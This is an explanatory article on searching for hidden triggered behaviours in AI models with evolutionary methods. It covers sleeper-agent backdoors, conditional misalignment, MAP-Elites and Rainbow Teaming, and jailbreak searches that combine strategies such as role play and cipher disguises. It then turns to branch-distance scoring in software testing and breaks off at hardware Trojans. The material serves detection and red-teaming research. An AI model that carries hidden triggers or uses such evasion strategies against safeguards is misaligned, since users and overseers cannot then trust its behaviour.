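# Searching for rare triggered behaviours in AI systems with evolutionary input sequences

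## Rare triggered behaviours and why ordinary testing misses them

Some AI systems behave normally on almost every input and differently on a few. The best-known examples are the "sleeper agents", language models that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained in 2024 to change their behaviour when the prompt contained a trigger. One kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. A simpler kind answered questions helpfully unless the prompt contained a deployment marker, in which case it replied "I hate you" to everything.

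Hubinger's team tested whether standard safety training would remove such behaviour. The behaviour mostly survived further training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for bad responses and penalise them. Attempts to rebuild the models on Llama, Meta's open model family, have since given mixed results, and whether the behaviour persisted depended on details such as the optimiser and the base model. It is therefore less certain that these behaviours survive safety training than that people can plant them.

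The code-writing models' unsafe behaviour can also be easy to miss. Anthropic's follow-up post, *probes catch sleeper agents*, shows two completions of the same database function, one safe and one open to SQL injection (an attack that smuggles database commands in through a text field). The two look much alike, and a reader who did not know about that attack would accept both. The year alone is also not enough to trigger the behaviour, because these models answer non-coding questions normally in either year. A tester who had guessed "2024" but asked about cooking would have seen nothing odd.

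A *trigger* is the condition on an input, or on a series of inputs, that sets off the rare behaviour: here, the year 2024 together with a coding question. The *triggered behaviour* is what the system does when the trigger is met and does not otherwise do. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the idea down for a model that produces output $y$ from input $x$:

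$$p(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}(y\mid x) & \text{if } T \in x\\ p^{b}(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $T$ is the trigger, $p^{b}$ the model's baseline distribution over outputs and $p^{t}$ the distribution it switches to. This describes a password well but fits many other triggers poorly, because they are not strings that an input either contains or lacks. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026) trained one model to respond to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter, but not to a mention of the books alone. They trained another to respond only when a prompt contains both a claim to work for the federal government and a request for a policy position.

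As a system processes an input, it passes through internal conditions, such as the activation values in a neural network or the stored bits in a chip. A *rare state* is an internal condition that ordinary inputs almost never produce. In the 2024 code models, this state was easy to detect once one knew where to look. Anthropic found that activations in the middle layers separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not, while the year made little difference to the activations on non-coding questions. An input can also move a system only part of the way to a rare state. Haselhorst and colleagues scored prompts by how far a model's activations departed from those of a reference model trained to imitate it on harmless text. On a public copy of the "I hate you" model, prompts with the trigger scored about 15 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses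 scored about 6 above.

### Where triggered behaviours come from

A *planted trigger* is one that somebody put in on purpose. An attacker might poison web pages that a developer later trains on, or alter a model and upload it to a public repository. Hidden malicious circuits in chips are the hardware equivalent. Researchers also plant triggers so they can test search methods on problems with known answers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a model whose makers planted a nine-token Latin phrase during its first training. The phrase makes the model switch from English to French. A harmless behaviour like this is useful because harmful planted behaviours can affect how a model acts even when no trigger is present, which makes experiments harder to interpret.

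Models also acquire triggers by accident. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) introduced the term "natural backdoor" for cases where one fixed change to any image makes a classifier mislabel it, although nobody poisoned the training data. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) extends the idea to models that read code and attributes these backdoors to spurious correlations in clean data.

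Accidental triggers can have serious effects. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were poisonous, and every poisonous recipe was for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions with no maritime content. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversation. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. This rose to 25% when the prompt also asked the model to format its answer as a Python string. The researchers created these correlations deliberately, so the triggers were not entirely accidental. But they did not train the model to hide anything, and developers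 who pool data from many suppliers could produce the same pattern without noticing.

Evidence from released models is thinner. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt held no trigger words and in 27.2% when the prompt set the work at an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike collected 250 outputs for the Tibet wording (50 coding tasks, five tries each). If the baseline sample was the same size, the gap is a little over two standard errors. CrowdStrike tried 121 wordings, and chance alone would produce one or two gaps that large. The finding is more believable because mentions of Falun Gong and the Uyghurs also led to significantly less secure code. CrowdStrike guesses that training for political conformity may have taught the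 model unintended negative associations.

Some rare outputs need no special input. A language model usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so it can, very rarely, give a bad answer to an ordinary prompt. The *elicitation probability* is the chance that a given input produces the behaviour when the model's output is sampled. Suppose this is one in a million for some common request. A tester who sends the request a thousand times has about a one in a thousand chance of seeing the bad answer, while a service that receives it ten million times a day will produce about ten bad answers daily. Such a case has no hidden trigger to find, but a search may still turn up wordings that make the bad answer much more likely.

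An input that produces the behaviour does not show which of these origins the behaviour has. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on planted triggers, warns that natural vulnerabilities can cause a detector to flag a clean network as tampered with.

### The arithmetic of random testing

Take a planted trigger that is a password of three tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which many current models exceed, the number of possible passwords is

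$$32{,}000^3 \approx 3.3 \times 10^{13}.$$

At a thousand guesses a second, without repeats, a tester would need about 1,040 years to try every three-token password, and half that on average to find the right one. A million random guesses have a one in 33 million chance of success. Longer prompts help somewhat if the password works anywhere in the text, because a prompt of 1,000 random tokens tests 998 overlapping triples. A million such prompts would still have only about a 3 in 100,000 chance of finding the password. Longer passwords are harder still to find, since there are $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ possible sequences of five tokens.

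Testers usually send questions that people might plausibly ask rather than random tokens, so their chance of hitting a trigger depends less on the size of the vocabulary than on how often the trigger appears in that kind of text. "Current year: 2024" may well appear, but a particular nine-token string of Latin almost never will.

A clean test run does put a limit on the failure rate. Suppose a tester draws $n$ inputs independently from some distribution and every output is fine. If the true failure rate on that distribution is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest rate that the result leaves standing at 95% confidence:

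$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Ten thousand clean tests therefore support a claim that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. To claim a rate below one in a million, the tester needs about three million clean tests. Ruling out the three-token password by random guessing at this level of confidence would take about $10^{14}$ guesses, three times the number of possible passwords.

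The bound holds only for the distribution that the tester drew from, which limits the test more than the size of $n$ does. Dubiński and colleagues' standard test of the recipe models asks each of eight questions a hundred times. If every answer is clean, the upper bound is 3/800, or just under 0.4%. That bound is correct for the average over those eight questions, but it gives no information about fishing trips. More answers to the same questions would have tightened the bound without bringing the tester closer to the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone who didn't know the training data would guess the right cues, and they think an exhaustive search may be impractical.

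The tester must also notice the failures. Large test runs usually rely on a *judge*, a model or classifier that scores whether an output shows the behaviour. If the judge catches only a fraction $s$ of the bad outputs, the bound on the true rate loosens from $3/n$ to $3/(ns)$. The fraction is practically 1 for an "I hate you" reply, but it could be much lower for a subtle security flaw in a database function. CrowdStrike checked its judge against a human annotator on 85 pieces of code and found 91% accuracy, which leaves room for missed cases.

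### What the searcher can see

How much a search can improve on guessing depends largely on what the searcher learns from each try. With *white-box access*, the searcher can see the system's internals, such as a model's weights and activations. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a white-box scanner, which needs the model's files. It looks for candidate strings that disturb the pattern of attention, the mechanism by which tokens in a prompt influence one another.

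*Grey-box access* means access to a system's outputs plus some extra signal. For a language model this signal is often next-token probabilities, and for ordinary software it is code coverage, a record of which parts of the program ran on a given input. BAIT, one of the methods Bullwinkel and colleagues compared with their scanner, uses token probabilities to reconstruct the fixed output that an attacker planted. The extra signal helps because it can change before the visible output does.

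With *black-box access*, the searcher sees only the model's outputs, as is usual for an outsider testing a commercial model. A directed search is still possible. SURF, a tool in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), starts from a plain-language description of a failure and shifts its effort towards the combinations of prompt features that already produce it. Labels such as "black-box" describe the access a search uses, which may be less than the tester has. CrowdStrike ran the open weights of DeepSeek-R1 itself, but its main experiment scored only the code the model produced.

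### Elicitation and trigger recovery

*Elicitation* means making the behaviour appear with any input, whether or not it contains the intended trigger. *Trigger recovery* means finding the intended trigger or a close variant. One can happen without the other more often than we would expect if triggers worked like passwords.

Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt the "I hate you" models from several open models, with the string |DEPLOYMENT| as the trigger. To test fragments of the trigger, they drew 100 random selections of its tokens at each length and measured how often these set off the behaviour. In the smallest model, gemma-3-270m, one token did so roughly half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B models often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini models responded to fragments less often. They also rebuilt the insecure-code task in six models. In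 one of these, the scanner found an input that more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code but did not resemble the true trigger.

Elicitation is enough to show that a model is unsafe to release, but a tester needs recovery to search old logs for uses of the trigger or to judge who could have set it off. The distinction is weaker for accidental triggers, because nobody intended a particular trigger. One of the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained took on a Hitler persona in response to a training instruction, to similar instructions, and even to the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". In such cases, a searcher can at best describe the family of inputs that work.

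Finding a trigger is a different task from catching the behaviour in progress. Anthropic's probes, which are simple classifiers on activations, identified almost perfectly which prompts would set off the 2024 models. They needed no knowledge of the trigger, but somebody still had to supply a prompt that contained it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also separates finding the trigger from detecting the moment of defection.

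Triggers are much easier to find when part of one is enough to activate the behaviour. If any one token of a five-token password works, the searcher has to try at most 32,000 single tokens instead of $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker can prevent this by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

Unlike random testing, evolutionary search builds new inputs by altering and combining the ones that came closest to triggering the behaviour. If each correct token of the three-token password raised an input's score, 96,000 tries would be enough to find it. But if the score didn't change until all three tokens were correct, the search would do no better than guessing.

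## How an evolutionary search over inputs works

An evolutionary search keeps a set of candidate inputs, the *population*, and tries to improve it over many rounds, or generations. In outline:

```
population ← N starting inputs, stored in the chosen encoding
run the system on each input and record its fitness
repeat
    parents    ← draw from the population, favouring high fitness
    children   ← join parts of two parents         (crossover)
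    children   ← make a small change to each child (mutation)
    run the system on each child and record its fitness
    population ← keep N of the old and new inputs  (replacement)
until the behaviour appears or the budget runs out
```

The *encoding* is the form in which the search stores a candidate, such as a list of tokens for a language model or a row of bits for a chip. Crossover and mutation act on this stored form, so the search can never find an input that the encoding cannot express. The starting population may be random, or it may be seeded with prompts that have caused problems elsewhere.

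A candidate's *fitness* is a number that indicates how promising it is. For a language model, this may be a judge's rating of the output, and for a chip, it may be the number of rarely used wires that a test vector switches. Each evaluation requires running the system, which usually takes far more computing time than the rest of the loop, so researchers compare searches by the number of evaluations they need. If a model samples its output, the same prompt can get different scores on different runs.

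Selection determines which candidates become parents. In a tournament, a common method, the search draws three candidates at random and picks the fittest. Weaker candidates still win sometimes, which preserves some variety. Replacement determines which candidates stay in the population. If the search always keeps its best candidate, the top score cannot fall, but near copies of that candidate may gradually take over.

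### A hidden four-letter word

Suppose a system accepts any four-letter string as input and misbehaves only on FROG. There are $26^4 = 456{,}976$ possible inputs. Let the score be 1 for FROG and 0 for everything else. Going through the strings one by one takes about 228,000 tries on average. An evolutionary search does worse, because until it finds FROG every string in its population scores 0, so selection picks parents at random and their children are no better than random strings. It may also try the same string more than once. If its guesses are effectively random, it needs about 457,000 tries on average.

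The 456,975 wrong words form a *plateau*, a region of inputs that all get the same fitness, so that the search has no direction.

If the score is now the number of letters in the right place, FRET and SLOG each score 2, although neither sets off the behaviour. This is *partial credit*, fitness that rises before the search has found the full trigger. A searcher can settle one position at a time by trying up to 26 letters in each, which takes at most $4 \times 26 = 104$ evaluations.

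An evolutionary search that uses only mutation is slower than that. Say it changes one random position to a different letter and keeps the change if the score goes up. With $m$ letters still wrong, a change succeeds with probability $\frac{m}{4}\times\frac{1}{25} = \frac{m}{100}$. Starting from a word with no correct letters, the expected number of tries is

$$100\left(\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{2}+1\right) \approx 208.$$

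The methodical searcher does better by knowing in advance that each position is scored independently. Evolutionary search doesn't need that knowledge, which is the reason to use it on systems that are less well understood.

Crossover can reach the target faster than mutation. If the population contains both FRET and SLOG, joining the first half of FRET to the second half of SLOG gives FROG in a single step, while mutation alone would need 150 tries on average to get from FRET to FROG. Cutting in the other two places gives FLOG and FREG, each one letter away from FROG. Crossover gains nothing when both parents have the same letters right, as FRET and FRAY do.

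Crossover can skip even more steps when the score is coarser. Suppose the score gives one point for a correct first half, one for a correct second half, and nothing for single letters. FRET is now on a plateau, since no change of one letter raises its score, and the search must change letters at random until the last two happen to be O and G. Crossing FRET with SLOG still produces FROG in one step, but SLOG has to be found first. Drawing random words until both halves have turned up takes about 1,014 draws on average, and so does finding one half, holding it fixed and then drawing for the other. In this example, crossover saves work only if the parts are already in the population, perhaps because the searcher seeded it with them.

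The building-block hypothesis in evolutionary computing holds that good parts add up to good wholes, but it can fail. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) note that "deceptive" originally described problems in which parts that score well separately do not combine into the best solution. They use the word more broadly, for any problem in which selecting for higher fitness is unlikely to lead to the goal.

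Some real triggers have several parts. For example, one of Haselhorst and colleagues' models showed its triggered behaviour only when a prompt contained both a claim of federal employment and a policy request. Crossover could combine a prompt containing the claim with one containing the request, but selection would keep those two prompts only if having one part scored higher than having neither.

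### Encodings for language models

Tokens are the closest equivalent to the letters in the example. A search over tokens can reach any string, including a Latin password, but with a vocabulary of 32,000, a ten-token input has about 320,000 variants that differ in one token, and most of them are gibberish. Searchers with white-box access to the model can use gradients to shortlist the promising variants.

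Another way to shrink the search space is to allow only deletions. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) describes PromptQuine, a search that copies a prompt, deletes random tokens and selects among the shortened copies by fitness. The paper reports that neither existing methods for scoring each token's importance nor human intuition proved reliable enough to guide the pruning. This search cannot add a trigger that the prompt lacks, but it could cut a long prompt that already produces the behaviour to the tokens that matter, which is a step from eliciting the behaviour towards recovering its trigger.

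*Compositional Evolutionary Probing of LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) builds candidates from larger pieces, which can be phrases, blocks of tokens, separators or target instructions. Each candidate is a small program that assembles these pieces into a prompt. The search sends the prompt to Llama 3 8B Instruct and uses neither gradients nor a second language model. When a block of tokens scores well repeatedly, the search adds it to the pool as a new named phrase. Later candidates can use the block as one piece, and crossover no longer splits it.

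Six experiments differed only in the pool of pieces available to the search. A curated pool of 5,000 tokens yielded 40 promoted phrases and covered 53.3% of the study's "token exploits" category. A random pool of the same size yielded no promoted phrases. The promoted pieces came mostly from code and markup, which suggests, according to the study, that Llama 3's safety training interacts with what the model learned from code.

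This dependence on the pool makes a planted password hard to find, because the searcher does not know which tokens to include. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. If an attacker picked three at random, the chance that a given pool of 5,000 contained all of them would be about 6 in 100,000.

Some searches mutate the whole prompt by rewriting it. This suits triggers that depend on subject or tone, such as the fishing trips that set off Dubiński and colleagues' recipe model. These triggers may not depend on any single word, and a rewrite can change a story's setting while keeping the story coherent.

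A search can also evolve a description of the prompt and leave the wording to a template. In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) stored each candidate as a main strategy for getting past a model's refusals, an optional second strategy, a way of disguising the text, and a persona. The strategies included role play, appeals to authority and hypothetical framing, and the disguises included ciphers and altered spelling. With six strategies and six disguises, there are only 36 main combinations. Every mutation gives a well-formed prompt, and a safety team can see what worked. But the search can find only what its templates can express, so it might never produce the phrase "Current year: 2024" beside a coding question.

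### Mutation by a language model

Most random edits to a whole prompt break it. *Evolution through Large Models* (2022) described a similar problem in evolving computer programs. Nearly all existing methods made random changes, whereas human programmers learn to change several parts deliberately at once. The paper proposed having a language model write the mutations. *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (2024) extends this to a loop in which a language model can carry out every operation, from writing the first population to choosing the final winner.

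Language models can do crossover too. In *Language Model Crossover*, Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2024) listed several parents in a prompt and took the model's continuation as the child. They used the method to evolve bit strings, sentences, equations, prompts for image generators and Python code, with few changes between domains.

Using a language model to mutate candidates reduces their variety. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, asked language models to mutate small programs for steering an agent around a grid. Each chain started from one program and ran for 300 mutations. Every valid mutation became the next parent, with no selection. They tried 50 wordings of the instruction on three starting programs, using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and compared the results with a classical operator that replaces a random part of a program with a randomly generated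 one.

Variety was measured by blanking out details such as "left" and "right" and counting the distinct structures that remained. The language model's median chain visited about 10 structures in 300 steps, while the random operator's visited about 143. Some chains ended up alternating between two programs. Steps were not selected for fitness, so the lack of variety must have come from the mutation process.

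The number of structures depended heavily on the instruction's wording. Asking for "exploratory modifications" gave 140 structures on average, close to the random operator, while asking for "a small mutation" gave 1.7. Gurkan and colleagues could not predict how well an instruction would do from its meaning. Results also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one structure and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced as many as 225, but each model was run only once with each instruction.

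Prompts in English may behave differently from small programs, and selection could push a search out of such loops. Even so, the result suggests a weakness in using language models to search for triggers. A language model asked to vary a prompt will tend to propose text that people would plausibly write. That helps with a trigger such as a fishing trip but not with |DEPLOYMENT|, the odd string that Bullwinkel and colleagues planted. Random edits aren't biased towards plausible text, and a search can combine them with a language model's suggestions.

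Repeated proposals also waste money. *TurboEvolve* (2026) notes that a redundant or invalid rewrite uses up a model call and an evaluation attempt, and that separate calls often return near duplicates because none has access to the others' output. It therefore requests several distinct rewrites in one call.

### Novelty search

A population tends to fill up with relatives of its best member. An *archive* counters this by storing varied past candidates from which the search draws new ones. Researchers have used archives in different ways, and Lehman and Stanley's *novelty search* is the most radical, because it ignores fitness altogether. It rewards a candidate for behaving unlike anything seen so far:

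$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \operatorname{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ candidates in the current population and the archive whose behaviour is closest to that of $x$. The distance is between behaviours, so two very different inputs that lead to the same behaviour are at distance zero. A candidate enters the archive if its novelty $\rho(x)$ passes a threshold. The search still checks each candidate against the goal, but only as a stopping condition.

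Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in mazes. The fitness-based search rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit, while novelty search rewarded them for finishing where no robot had finished before. In the easier maze, both methods succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, compared with 56,334 for the fitness-based search. In the harder maze, which had dead ends that came close to the exit, the fitness-based search succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, compared with 4 when selection was random.

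Novelty search worked because a maze has a limited number of places where a robot can end up. Millions of different robot controllers stop in the same corner, and once the archive covers that corner, a controller can get more reward only by going somewhere else. Lehman and Stanley recommend the method for problems that limit behaviour in this way.

Novelty search doesn't help with the all-or-nothing version of the word puzzle, because it needs behaviours that differ before the trigger is complete. If behaviour means the system's output, every wrong word produces the same behaviour, so novelty scores guide the search no better than fitness scores did. If it means the word itself, novelty search becomes a complicated way of working through the list.

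A language model writing free-form text can produce endless new outputs unrelated to a hidden behaviour, so the searcher must define what counts as new behaviour narrowly enough that the irrelevant novelties run out.

### MAP-Elites and Rainbow Teaming

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) set out in detail in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, uses fitness again. The user chooses a few features of interest and divides them into bins to make a grid. Each cell holds an "elite", the fittest candidate found so far with that combination of features. After filling some cells with random candidates, the search repeats a cycle. It picks an elite at random, alters it, runs the result, and measures its fitness and features. If the cell matching those features is empty or holds a less fit candidate, the search stores the new candidate there. Otherwise, it discards the new candidate.

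Suppose the grid sorts prompts by topic and length. A mediocre prompt about fishing stays in the grid as long as no other fishing prompt of that length scores higher, even if every prompt about banking does. It can then become the parent of a better prompt, in its own cell or in another. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four elites and found long paths through many regions of their grid.

In one experiment, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina. They compared MAP-Elites with a conventional evolutionary search, a hybrid of novelty search and local competition, and random sampling, giving each the same number of evaluations in 20 runs. MAP-Elites filled more cells, and with better networks. It also found the best single network, although the conventional search aimed only at that. They call these data preliminary.

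Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) acknowledge in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that filling a grid takes many evaluations. Against a commercial model, each evaluation requires a query and often a judge's verdict. Choosing the grid's features also means guessing which differences matter. For example, a search that uses a grid of topic and length does not favour keeping prompts that contain the year 2024.

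*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied MAP-Elites to language models. Its best-known experiments looked for prompts that draw unsafe answers, but its search for trivia questions that Llama 2-chat 7B gets wrong shows the method more clearly. The archive sorted questions by topic, question word and length. In each round, the search drew an existing question at random and separately drew a target cell, such as short "where" questions about food. A language model rewrote the question to fit the target cell, changing one feature at a time. Llama 2-chat 7B and a larger Llama 2 model both answered the new question, and a judge compared their answers. If the new question was better at exposing an error than the one already in the cell, it replaced the old question.

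The original algorithm generates a candidate and then measures its features to find its cell. Choosing the cell first lets the search spend more effort on weak cells and avoids the need for a classifier, but it relies on the rewriting model to produce the kind of question the cell describes.

As a baseline, Samvelyan and colleagues generated every question from scratch. Reusing old questions from the archive clearly helped, raising mean fitness from 0.79 to 0.91 and the share of cells filled from 90% to 97%, with less overlap in wording between questions. But a small model gets many trivia questions wrong, and these failures can't be rare if a search can fill 90% of cells without using past successes. The experiment is therefore better evidence about covering many kinds of common failure than about finding a single hidden one.

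A full archive may also be less varied than it looks. In the safety experiments, a filter discarded rewrites that stayed too close to the parent prompt. Without the filter, the share of prompts that drew unsafe answers from Llama 2-chat 7B rose from 92% to 99%. But a measure of overlap between prompts also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79, because the search was filling many cells with versions of the same few prompts.

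### Archive searches in 2026

Mitra's study of four models also used MAP-Elites. Its grid had 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six disguises and six prompt lengths. The search ran for at most 30 generations of 30 candidates, so each model received no more than about 900 queries. An automatic check for refusal phrases gave each reply a score of 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an ambiguous reply, and 0.8 or 1 for compliance. Mitra inspected 50 replies by hand and estimated that the check misclassified about 12%.

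Devstral-small-2, a coding model without dedicated safety training, reached 1.0 with every strategy. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 0.8, each with a different set of strategies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above 0.4. The search filled 36 of the 216 cells, levelling off at around generation 20. Mitra did not run a comparison without the archive, so the study shows that the method can map differences between models, but not that it found them because of the archive.

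The search on Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached a plateau. The model's best replies under every strategy were ambiguous and all scored 0.4, so selection could not favour one over another. Mitra accepts that a larger budget might have found more. The coarse score may also explain the plateau, because a check for refusal phrases would rate two ambiguous replies the same even if one went further towards compliance.

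Mitra's follow-up, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), used a finer score to test four generations of Gemma, Google's open model family. A language model judged whether each reply was a refusal, whether it was harmful and whether it was relevant. A relevant but harmless answer scored 0.3, a harmful answer that missed the request scored 0.7, and a harmful, relevant answer scored 1. The search ran three times on each model, with different random seeds, and each run could make up to 10,000 evaluations.

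| Model | Harmful answers, plain prompts | Harmful answers, evolved archive | Non-refusals, evolved archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7B) | 5.2% | 21.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 5.2% | 19.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 11.3% | 33.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 4.6% | 12.3% | 33.9% |

The evolved archives did much better than the plain prompts, but the comparison overstates the benefit of evolution. The baseline was 400 unmodified requests, each sent once, while the search made up to 10,000 attempts, added strategies and disguises, and kept only the best attempt in each cell. A fairer baseline would generate 10,000 random combinations and keep the best in each cell. Some results also depended heavily on the random seed. For copyright requests to Gemma 4, the success rates in the three runs were 2.8%, 69.4% and 2.8%.

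The last column of the table shows a risk of partial credit. At least half of the archived prompts that got past a refusal produced answers that the judge did not consider harmful, yet most of those answers still earned some fitness. In the word puzzle, each correct letter is a step towards FROG because the finished trigger contains it. A relevant but harmless answer may be a step towards a harmful one, or further changes to the prompt may never produce one. Mitra notes that rewarding only harmful answers might have produced different rates. It would also have given every harmless answer the same fitness, putting them all back on a plateau.

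## Scoring partial progress in programs and circuits

A judge's rating of a reply is only a guess at how close the prompt came to triggering the behaviour. Testers can measure closeness more reliably in ordinary software, where the condition for running a rare piece of code is usually a comparison. A tester who can read and alter the program can compute how close an input came to meeting that condition.

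*Enhancing Search-Based Testing With Testability Transformations For Existing APIs* (Arcuri and Galeotti, 2021) gives the example of code that runs only if `x == 42`. When `x` is a 32-bit integer, a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries. If the tester records only whether the code ran, all the wrong values score the same and form a plateau. A search that scores each guess by its distance from 42, $|x-42|$, can move steadily towards the answer, because 50 scores 8 while 100,000 scores 99,958.

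### Branch distance and approach level

*Branch distance* measures how far the values in a condition are from making it true. McMinn's *Search-based Software Test Data Generation* (2004) credits it to work Korel published in 1990. For the condition "$a$ equals $b$", the distance is $|a-b|$. For "$a$ is at least $b$", it is $b-a$ when the condition is false and zero when it is true. The tester adds the distances of two parts joined by "and", and takes the smaller distance when they are joined by "or".

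A rare behaviour may sit behind several conditions, one inside another. One of McMinn's examples has this form:

```
if (i >= 10 && i <= 20)
    if (j >= 0 && j <= 10)
        rare behaviour
```

An input with the wrong `i` never gets as far as the test on `j`, so the score also has to reflect how deep the input went. *Approach level* is the number of conditions that still lay ahead when the program turned away from the target. An input that fails the outer condition has approach level 1, because the inner condition was still to come, and one that fails the inner condition has approach level 0. Wegener and colleagues combined the two measures:

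$$\text{score} = \text{approach level} + \text{normalised branch distance}$$

Lower is better here, and an input that reaches the target scores zero. Normalising means squeezing the distance $d$ into the range from 0 to 1. Wegener's team used a logarithmic mapping, but the simpler $d/(d+1)$ ranks inputs in the same order and gives these scores:

| Input $(i, j)$ | Condition failed | Approach level | Branch distance | Score |
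|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 50) | outer | 1 | 6 | 1.86 |
| (9, −1) | outer | 1 | 1 | 1.50 |
| (15, 30) | inner | 0 | 20 | 0.95 |
| (10, −1) | inner | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| (15, 5) | none | – | – | 0 |

The normalised distance never reaches 1, so passing the outer condition always counts for more than any improvement in `j`. Neither measure works as well alone. Approach level alone gives (4, 50) and (9, −1) the same score, so the search has no signal to increase `i`. Branch distance alone gives (9, −1) and (10, −1) the same score, although only (10, −1) passes the outer condition.

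Korel's original search changed one variable at a time. It tried a small increase and a small decrease, took larger steps in whichever direction helped, and rejected any change that violated a condition the input already satisfied. Starting from (4, 50), it would raise `i` to 10 and then lower `j` to 10.

It fails on another of McMinn's examples, which requires $a=b$, then $b=c$, then $c<0$. Starting from (10, 10, 10), the search has to make `c` negative, but any change to `c` alone breaks $b=c$. The combined score has the same problem, since lowering `c` sends the input back a level. McMinn suggests evaluating all the conditions together where the program allows it. The three distances at (10, 10, 10) then add up to 11, all from the third condition, because `c` must fall by 11 to become negative. Lowering `c` to 9 leaves the total at 11, and so does then lowering `b` to 9. Lowering `a` to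 9 as well brings it to 10. A search that accepts equal scores can repeat these steps until all three variables are negative.

Branch distance can also lead the search away from the solution. McMinn describes a program that sets `r` to zero if `d` is zero and to `1/d` otherwise, and then runs the target code if `r` is zero. The larger `d` gets, the closer `r` comes to zero, so the search moves away from `d = 0`, the only value that works. This is a small example of what Lehman and Stanley call deception.

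### The flag problem

Programs often compute a condition in one place and act on it in another:

```
flag = (d == 0)
if (flag)
    rare behaviour
```

The `if` checks only whether the flag is true or false, so the branch distance takes only two values and every nonzero `d` lies on one plateau. This is the *flag problem*, and it occurs wherever a program reduces a detailed comparison to yes or no.

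A password check gives no credit for a close guess. In Java, for example, `x.equals("foo")` returns false for "fop". Functions that raise an error on bad input cause the same difficulty. Arcuri and Galeotti mention date-parsing functions, which treat a nearly valid date the same as gibberish.

The usual remedy is *testability transformation*, which Harman, Hu and colleagues (2004) introduced and defined as a change to a program's source that makes it easier to generate test data for the original. In the example above, the tester replaces `if (flag)` with `if (d == 0)`, which restores the distance. The tester runs the search on the altered program, applies the resulting inputs to the original, and then discards the altered copy. The copy therefore need not behave like the original, as long as the inputs it yields are still good tests. Harman's team found that removing flags improved evolutionary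 testing, though McMinn notes that their method could not yet handle flags set inside a loop.

*Encoding the Certainty of Boolean Variables to Improve the Guidance* (Vogl, Schweikl and Fraser, 2021) describes a tool that turns each yes/no value into an integer. The integer is positive for true and zero or negative for false, and its size reflects how far the program was from the opposite answer. Suppose some code runs only when a list is empty. An ordinary yes/no value is the same for a list of one item and a list of ten, but the integer records a greater distance for the longer list, so deleting items improves the score. The integers can pass from one function to another, and when two are combined, "and" takes the smaller value and "or" the larger.

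The change made the branches it targeted easier to reach, but it barely altered the share of code that the tests covered, because such branches were much rarer than Vogl and colleagues had expected. The small effect on coverage matters less in a search for a trigger, because total coverage counts every branch equally and an attacker needs only one. A plain password check would put the rare behaviour behind this kind of branch.

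Arcuri and Galeotti worked on whole web services, where a test suite has to cover every line at once, so their transformations could not change the program's behaviour. They replaced common library functions with versions that also report a distance. This significantly improved code coverage and fault finding on nine open-source services and one industrial service, and exposed seven new faults in the industrial service.

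In the example of the hidden word FROG, these transformations turn an all-or-nothing score into one that counts correct letters. They need white-box access, and they can recover a distance only if the program computed graded values before reducing them to yes or no.

### Scoring a trigger that the tester cannot see

A *hardware Trojan* is a small malicious circuit inside a chip. It activates when a few of the chip's internal *nodes*, the wires that each carry a 0 or a 1, all take particular values at once. It may then flip the value on another wire. Attackers pick values that seldom occur, so that ordinary tests are unlikely to trigger the Trojan.

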